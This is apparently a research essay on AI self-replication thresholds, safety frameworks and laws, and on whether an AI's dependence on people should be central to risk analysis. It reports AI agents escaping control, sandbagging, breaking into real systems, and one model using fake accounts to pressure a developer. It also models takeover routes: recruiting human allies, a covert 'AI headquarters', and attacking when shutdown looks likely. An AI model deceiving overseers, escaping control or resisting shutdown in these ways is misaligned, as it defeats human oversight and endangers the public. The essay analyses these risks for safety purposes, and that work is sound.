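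After the attack, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models behind the agents may have entered a risk category that OpenAI's policy treats as extremely dangerous. The closest match is the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The agents worked without detailed direction, but it is less clear whether the target was hardened, because they got in with login details that people had left exposed.

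By February 2025, Google DeepMind no longer had a separate level for replication. It reserves its "critical capability levels" for threats that need the most rigorous governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its September 2025 update covered misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down, which could include a model that copies itself. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

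### Whether rules loosened as scores rose

Anthropic had already removed its trigger and OpenAI had reclassified replication by May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the model behind Palisade's 6% result. The dates therefore don't support the conclusion in Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* that companies loosened safeguards almost in step with the rise in ability. The article's timeline is also out of order, listing "late 2024" after May 2025.

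A weaker version of the charge is better supported. The AI Security Institute's measure of replication ability rose steeply between 2023 and 2025, and the two companies weakened their rules during those years. Neither company restored a trigger after the later results.

Commercial pressure may have contributed, but there are other explanations. METR, which had helped design the original test, gave rogue replication a lower priority in November 2024, a month after Anthropic's change. Anthropic also already applies ASL-3 protections to its most capable models because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, so a replication trigger at the 2023 level would change little for those models today. Nobody has written a trigger for a more independent system, though one could still matter.

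### The inability argument

Replication requires several abilities, so a developer can try to rule it out by showing that a model lacks one of them, without testing the whole process. This is called the *inability argument*. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 0% on replication tasks across 100 trials, although it completed some of the steps. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked.

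The reasoning is valid, but both of its premises can be wrong. An ability may be necessary on only some routes. For example, an agent that takes over machines instead of renting them does not need to pass identity checks. A model may also fail a test that it could pass with a better harness, more attempts or further training, or it may underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

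Small samples can also miss rare successes. If 100 equally difficult trials all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, which matters when a company runs thousands of agents.

The argument weakens as scores rise because fewer failures are left to support it. Suppose a model fails tests of six necessary abilities, and each failure has an independent 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all six are misleading is 0.2⁶, or about one in 16,000. Once the model passes five of the tests, the argument depends on the sixth alone, and the chance of error is one in five. The one-in-16,000 figure is too low, since a poor harness or deliberate underperformance would affect all six tests together.

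Anthropic has had a similar problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for its most capable models instead of relying on those judgements alone.

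Such a report needs other kinds of evidence. Anthropic's policy allows a safety case to "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible. Later, the developer has to add some combination of restricted access, monitoring and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive or sabotage. OpenAI lists similar claims a developer could make about misalignment risk. The model might be incapable of causing the harm, it might reliably follow good values or instructions, people and other AI systems might catch it in time, or the system's design might deny it the access it needs.

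Some of these replacements stop working once a model escapes. Monitoring and restricted access work on the developer's machines, so they can help stop exfiltration but can't restrain a copy already running elsewhere. Only the model's training goes with the copy, and whoever holds the weights can change that training. In 2023 Anthropic thought that further training costing less than 1% as much as the original training could almost certainly remove a model's safety training.

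Open-weight models are in this position from the day of release. Once their developers can no longer argue that the models are incapable of self-replication, they will have to either argue that the world's defences can cope with copies nobody controls or accept that they should not publish the weights.

### Laws and international statements

Governments have built on the companies' safety frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But a law that requires a company to publish and follow a safety framework doesn't restore a replication threshold that the company has removed.

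European rules are the most explicit about replication. The recitals of the AI Act, which explain the law but aren't binding by themselves, mention models that make copies of themselves among the possible systemic risks. Live in the Future correctly says that the Act sets no limit on self-replication, but the recitals contradict its claim that the Act does not specifically address it.

Developers can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication as one possible source. *Safety & Security Framework* (2025) uses the same wording. Developers that sign the code agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including any in which a model exfiltrates its own weights.

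OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the European code and California's law. The framework's account of loss of control resembles the code's, but its list of sources omits self-replication, although it includes self-improvement twice. The closest it comes to self-replication is an example in the highest of its three tiers, a model that can acquire resources and expand "against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

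California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risks but doesn't name self-replication. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Such an incident can involve a model evading the control of its developer or user. It can also involve a model that, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

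Developers in California must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include exfiltration of model weights, but only if it results in death or injury. If a model copied itself out and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the exfiltration itself, but might still have to report that the model had deceived it.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a stricter bill that listed the escape of model weights among possible safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. California's definitions are therefore probably a better guide to New York's rules than the original bill.

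The strongest wording is in the red lines cited by Clymer and colleagues, which have no legal force. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on them at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They state that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also sets no rules, but it distinguishes ability, inclination and opportunity, of which a replication score measures only ability.

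### What the rules measure

Most of these texts concern either an ability or the harm that follows from it. Some also mention people, in different roles.

| Text | What it looks for | The part people play |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 trigger | Success on half of a set of tasks | Testers supply what the tasks need and don't interfere |
| Anthropic's 2023 sketch of higher levels | Survival in the real world | Opponents trying to shut the system down |
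| OpenAI's replication category | Ability to survive, spread and cause severe harm | Someone may or may not have given the order |
| OpenAI's long-range autonomy category | Long series of actions that could cause severe harm | No human direction |
| EU code of practice | Loss of control and its sources | People who should be able to direct, change or stop the model |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm | For attacks and crimes, no meaningful human oversight |
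| Beijing red line | Copying or self-improvement | Human approval and assistance required |

Anthropic's old levels come closest to a scale of independence, but they measure how much opposition a system could withstand rather than how much help it needs. OpenAI's long-range autonomy category and SB 53 are based on whether anyone directed or oversaw the system, and don't account for people who host it, pay it or unknowingly run it on their machines.

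Of these texts, only the Beijing statement makes human assistance a condition, and it doesn't specify what kind or how much. None of them requires a developer to report which people a system would still need after leaving the developer's control, or how easily those people could refuse to help.

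## Whether human dependence should be a central quantity in risk analysis

Requiring developers to report which people an escaped system would need is worthwhile only if those people affect the risk. One argument is that they affect it greatly, and that analysts should track human dependence as closely as they now track a model's abilities. Several writers make parts of this argument, and the full version is reconstructed from their work.

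### The argument

1. Where an AI system needs people, those people can notice what it is doing, refuse to help or cut off its supplies.
2. Part of today's safety rests on this.
3. An AI system that needs people has a reason not to destroy them.
4. Both protections weaken as the system's dependence on people falls.
5. People can observe that fall before they can observe the system's intentions.

AI Impacts argues that an AI has a reason to spare the people who keep it running, and that people would notice it becoming independent of them sooner than they would notice it lying about its aims. Cotra agrees that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing the last person, and suggests watching for steps toward this.

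The claims about refusal, present safety and weakening protection come from a debate about institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them, and will serve them less well as that dependence disappears. The application to a single AI system and the conclusion that dependence on humans should be a central quantity are both part of the reconstruction. None of these writers states that conclusion.

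### Five chances to stop a plan

Suppose a misaligned system's plan must get past five people, such as a cloud company's salesperson and a bank's fraud officer, and each independently has a 30% chance of stopping it. The plan gets past all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the system finds a way to do without three of them, the probability rises to 0.7², or 49%. The plan is then almost three times as likely to work, even though the remaining two people are as careful as before.

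The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that the system tells everyone the same cover story. Half the time the story is good and each person has a 5% chance of stopping the plan, and the other half it is poor and each has a 55% chance. Each person still stops the plan 30% of the time on average, but when one person fails to stop it, the others are now more likely to fail too.

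| How the decisions are related | Success against five people | Success against two |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17% | 49% |
| Everyone hears the same cover story | 40% | 55% |
| Everyone relies on one shared check | 70% | 70% |

If the people a plan depends on are all given the same cover story, no longer needing three of them raises the plan's chance of success by about 40%, rather than almost tripling it. If five people all rely on the same check, they protect no better than one person would, so an analyst learns nothing from the number of people involved.

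Real failures often share a cause, and an agent can create that shared cause. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during the British tests the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. A developer may mistake one agent's messages supporting a change for the separate judgements of several people.

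The example also assumes that the plan needs all five people, whereas an agent often needs only one of several possible helpers. If ten hosting companies each independently had a 90% chance of turning the agent away, it would still find a host 65% of the time. A simple count of the people an AI deals with doesn't distinguish between people it can't avoid, who make it easier to stop, and alternative helpers, who make it harder to stop.

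Correlation between attempts can also help defenders. An agent with a 17% chance per attempt has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. But if the first person to refuse warns everyone else, the later attempts may have almost no chance of succeeding.

### Whether people would refuse

An AI system may be able to get people's help even when they would object to its aims. In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky considers whether AI systems could defeat humanity, leaving aside whether they would want to. He thinks they could recruit human allies by deceiving or blackmailing them, giving them profitable ideas, or truthfully promising to treat them better once AI was in charge. The allies could then rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters". Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities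 might struggle to detect or respond to the danger.

A single human ally could get an AI system past many checks at once. No model passed the identity checks in RepliBench, but a person with a registered company and a bank account would pass them and could then rent machines for thousands of copies. The system would then need to keep only that person's cooperation, rather than get past many strangers.

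AI Impacts answers that an AI would need all the relevant workers to cooperate to keep the chip industry and the power grid running. They live all over the world and hold different beliefs, so persuading or enslaving them all would be much harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group. This is a good answer for an AI that has openly attacked humanity. Before an attack, however, the workers would keep the power on because it is their job. The AI would not have to persuade them, and their ability to refuse would matter only once they knew they had a reason to.

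Refusing to help an AI system may eventually become dangerous. Karnofsky suggests that an AI headquarters could gain enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. People could still cut off its electricity, but they would have to accept retaliation. An AI system's dependence on people therefore gives them a chance to refuse, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. How much protection this gives depends on what the helpers know and what they would risk by refusing.

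### What keeps present systems in check

The best outside evidence on why today's models cause little catastrophic harm comes from METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It examined Anthropic's claim that its misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

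METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already cited limited capabilities as one reason to think that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Read literally, this evidence favours capability as the central quantity, since METR does not list dependence on people among its reasons. But some of the abilities that models lack are ones they would need to manage without people's cooperation. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied rogue deployments at four companies, found that the small deployments agents could plausibly start would not have been highly robust against security and monitoring.

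Some present safety rests on human dependence, at least inside the companies that host the agents, because a rogue deployment that can't survive discovery lasts only until someone finds it. This protection may weaken, since METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It also depends on people looking for rogue deployments, and Jurkovic and colleagues concluded, based on examples not in the public report, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

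Even if limited ability explains most of the safety, analysts have reason to measure dependence on humans separately, because the two can change independently. When a company lets an agent approve its own purchases, fewer people can stop the agent even though its model is no more capable. If a power company keeps human operators, even a very capable AI system would still need them. A capability test before release would not detect either of these differences.

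### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied in a post that both sides can lose a conflict. It wrote that "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI), because if everyone died while power stations and chip factories still needed staff, the AI would lose the system that sustained it.

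This reasoning applies only to an AI that values its future. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI may have no long-term goals, but argues that it would then have less reason to seek power. Control over resources is useful for almost any long-term goal, which is why many researchers expect misaligned AI systems to seek it. An AI with a short-term goal could still be dangerous, because it might achieve that goal before its chips wore out. AI Impacts also points out that some people commit murder-suicide, so intelligence does not rule out such behavior.

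An AI that does value its future may still have little to lose by attacking. Suppose, as a simplification, that it cares only about surviving. If it waits, people will shut it down or retrain it with probability *q*. If it kills everyone, it will survive without them with probability *s*. Attacking is better when *s* exceeds 1 − *q*. An AI with a 10% chance of being shut down or retrained would therefore need more than a 90% chance of surviving alone, but if the first risk rose to 90%, any chance of survival above 10% would be enough.

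This puts two of the protections in tension. The better people become at catching misaligned systems, the less such a system has to lose by making a desperate attack. The tension is probably minor for now because no current system could kill everyone, and catching a system early keeps it from gaining that ability. It would matter more for a system that could already do so.

The argument also gives an AI no reason to protect people it doesn't need. If an AI population needed the work of ten million people, it could lose 99% of humanity and still have about 80 million people left, though the survivors might not have the right skills or live in the right places. It could also keep its workers alive under terrible conditions. Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes people being enslaved or forcibly contained as well as killed. "Suicide" is therefore an argument against the quick extinction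 that Yudkowsky described, and applies much less to other catastrophes.

### Control without self-sufficiency

Human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. Slave owners relied on enslaved people to do most of their work and still kept power over them for centuries. An AI population might likewise take control long before it could run its own mines and chip factories, as Cotra concedes.

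Karnofsky estimates how large such a population could be without assuming that each AI is cleverer than a person. He imagines that around 2036, a company trains the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely. The computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than a thousand times the number of people Intel or Google employs, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more machines.

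All of these copies would need electricity and chips that people supply. Karnofsky accepts that people could hinder them by unplugging servers, but takes little comfort from this. He expects companies to deploy AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, and possibly to give them control of robots and weapons. The systems could behave well until they had a good chance of winning together. People would have helped them at every stage, and few would have had an obvious reason to refuse.

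The estimate is less informative about the years after such a takeover, when dependence might matter most. While the AI systems needed human workers, a strike or revolt could force concessions or bring the systems down. People would lose that last means of recovery once the systems no longer needed them. So although human dependence may be a poor guide to whether AI systems could take control, it may be more useful for judging whether people could ever regain it.

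### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe *gradual disempowerment*, a loss of control that does not require any AI to rebel or escape. Companies and governments replace people with AI because it works better or costs less, until people have little influence over what those institutions do.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, boycott a company or go on strike. They also influence them implicitly, because institutions can't function without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues consider the implicit influence easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

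In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and for more than a century about 60% of output has gone to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn because others need their work. If AI did most of the work, a smaller share of income would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to serve them, even while output was growing quickly.

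Governments need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. According to historical research cited by Kulveit and colleagues, this need encouraged states to provide education and political rights. Their main example of a state that needs its citizens less is the *rentier state*, which gets much of its income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to its citizens. Soldiers and police officers are a more direct check because they can refuse an order to attack a crowd, a risk that a government with automated forces would not face.

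Culture has a similar limit, since an ideology that destroyed the community holding it used to die out with that community. The chatbot personas that spread through users' posts are still limited in this way. If AI systems passed ideas to one another, an idea could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who once held it.

Using one institution to correct another may not restore the bargaining power that people have lost. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence the government against such policies.

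Most of the evidence on this account is historical, and some of it counts against it. Governments spend a great deal on retired people, whose labour they no longer need. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. Voting and established institutions may therefore protect people better than the paper suggests. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired Norwegians live in a country that still needs its workers and soldiers. No government has yet been able to do without nearly all of its people, so neither side can test its view directly.

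*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. If social disruption delayed progress, institutions might need people for much longer. This objection challenges the forecast but doesn't address what would happen to people if institutions did stop needing them.

The institutional argument also concerns different people from the argument about rogue AI. An AI industry that relied on a few thousand technicians would fail Cotra's test of self-sufficiency, and killing those technicians would still be suicidal for the AIs. But almost everyone else could already have lost the influence they had from being needed. A single measure of dependence could look reassuring while most people were losing power.

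### Whether people would see it coming

A model's intentions are hard to observe. In March, METR (2026) warned that models' ability to recognise tests might weaken the alignment results for Claude Opus 4.6. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Mines and chip factories are easier to observe because they are large, take years to build and employ people who can talk to journalists.

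Cotra proposes using this difference in the near term. Even a model that attempted a takeover within months would be trying to rely less on people, so investigators can work out what its first steps would be and look for them. But companies have ordinary reasons to take many of the same steps. A new factory that runs without staff is evidence that dependence has fallen, but it doesn't indicate what the AI systems inside will do. Measuring dependence is therefore more useful for showing how much protection remains than for warning about a particular system.

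Dependence on cloud firms and other digital services can fall much faster than dependence on upkeep, and with less warning. An agent could recruit an accomplice or find a second host in an afternoon, and the headquarters that Karnofsky describes would look like an ordinary business. The claim that people can observe falling dependence is therefore convincing for upkeep, but much weaker for the help a rogue agent would need first.

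Wages could be a misleading indicator of how much the economy needs people. In a simple economic model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. The paper recommends tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital. It also suggests measuring how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These figures would help assess the institutional argument, but they wouldn't show what a particular escaped agent needed.

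People may also notice a change but act too late. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover, but compares them to those before a civil war, when people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win. His comparison is about coordinated action rather than industrial change, so it doesn't show that a slow decline in AI's dependence on humans would be equally hard to stop. But it suggests that people should agree on a response before the signs appear.

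### Kinds of need that do not add up

Dependence on a hosting company and dependence on chip makers can't be measured in the same unit. An agent with no other machine stops at once if its host cuts it off, while a large AI population could run for years on the chips it has if chip makers stopped supplying it. Counting the people involved is a poor substitute, because a worm on two million captured devices relies on far more people than an agent on one rented server but is much harder to stop.

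Falling dependence doesn't always reduce protection. Replacing ten million interchangeable workers with a thousand irreplaceable technicians might make a strike easier to organise, because a thousand people can talk to one another. It might also make the workers easier to coerce, which is Cotra's worry about small numbers. Which effect would be stronger depends on whether the technicians were free to leave, and that can't be determined from the total number of workers.

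*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk along several dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, how competent the AI is, and whether one agent or many are involved. This avoids the problem of a single scale. For gradual loss of control, it lists AI competence as "variable" because widespread use can displace people even if no single system is especially capable. Keeping several separate measurements of dependence would fit this approach.

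Analysts can still compare systems without adding everything up. Engineers studying a power grid look for the smallest set of parts whose failure would bring it down. The equivalent for an AI system is the smallest group of people whose refusal would stop it, together with how long it would keep running after they refused. The table applies both measures to five simplified cases.

| System | Smallest group that could stop it by refusing | Time it could continue |
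|---|---|---|
| Agent on its developer's servers | The developer | Seconds or minutes |
| Agents that can rent only through one marketplace | The marketplace | Until their leases end |
| Worm on captured household devices | Many device owners or internet providers | Weeks or months |
| AI population that runs its own power supply but not its chip factories | The chip factories' staff | Years |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Nobody | Indefinitely |

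This measure treats alternatives correctly, because an agent with ten willing hosts can continue until all ten refuse. Analysts can also use it to identify whom to warn. It doesn't cover whether those people would realise they needed to act. OpenAI belonged in the first row throughout the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but its agents kept working for days.

### Capability, alignment, access and speed

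Analysts already have other candidates for a central quantity, such as capability, but none works well alone. METR's reviews show how much current safety arguments rely on models' limited capability, and those arguments weaken as models improve.

*Alignment* would make many of the other measurements unnecessary if anyone could verify it. An AI system that reliably did what people wanted would pose little danger of a takeover, even if it needed no human help. Of the eight main claims in Anthropic's August report, several concern misalignment and the likely harm from it, others concern hidden capabilities and safeguards, and none is specifically about which people a model would need. But risk analysis can't rely on alignment alone. A well-behaved model may follow the orders of someone who wants to do harm, and Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power even if every AI system did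 what its owner asked.

Access explains several 2026 incidents better than dependence does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The models depended on people for computing power and instructions throughout, but this dependence did not protect the organisations.

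A mistaken connection gives a model an opportunity, but the outcome also depends on how the model behaves. According to a critic whose list appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic called these incidents "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals" in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. The British tests separate access from behaviour more clearly, because the testers deliberately gave the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. It took no such actions in the other 34, although it had the same kind of access.

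The largest risks at present may come from systems that have all the human help they need. Anthropic considers its models less likely to cause catastrophic harm through use outside the company than through use inside it. An agent that does a developer's research can sabotage that research without escaping or persuading anyone to rent a server. Dependence on humans also offers no protection when a criminal directs an AI system, because the person it depends on wants the harm to happen.

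*Speed* determines how useful the other measurements are. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research by the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If AI systems began speeding up their own development, a survey of who could still stop them might be out of date within months. Physical industry would probably change more slowly than software, so the survey's findings on upkeep would stay accurate longest.

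An AI system's dependence on people matters most when harm takes a long time to unfold. An attack that does its damage in an hour may be over before any of the attacker's suppliers notice. A rogue AI population that needs months to grow gives its suppliers many chances to act, and an AI government that still needed workers would remain vulnerable to them for years. Analysts can therefore reasonably treat human dependence as central to whether people could recover from a loss of control, but treating it as central to AI risk as a whole would give too little weight to sabotage, misuse and fast attacks.

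METR's assessment of rogue deployments would be a practical place to start, because METR already evaluates how well a deployment could withstand attempts to stop it. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. For each kind of deployment, the evaluators could also record who would have to act to end it, whether those people would know, and how long the agents could continue if they refused.
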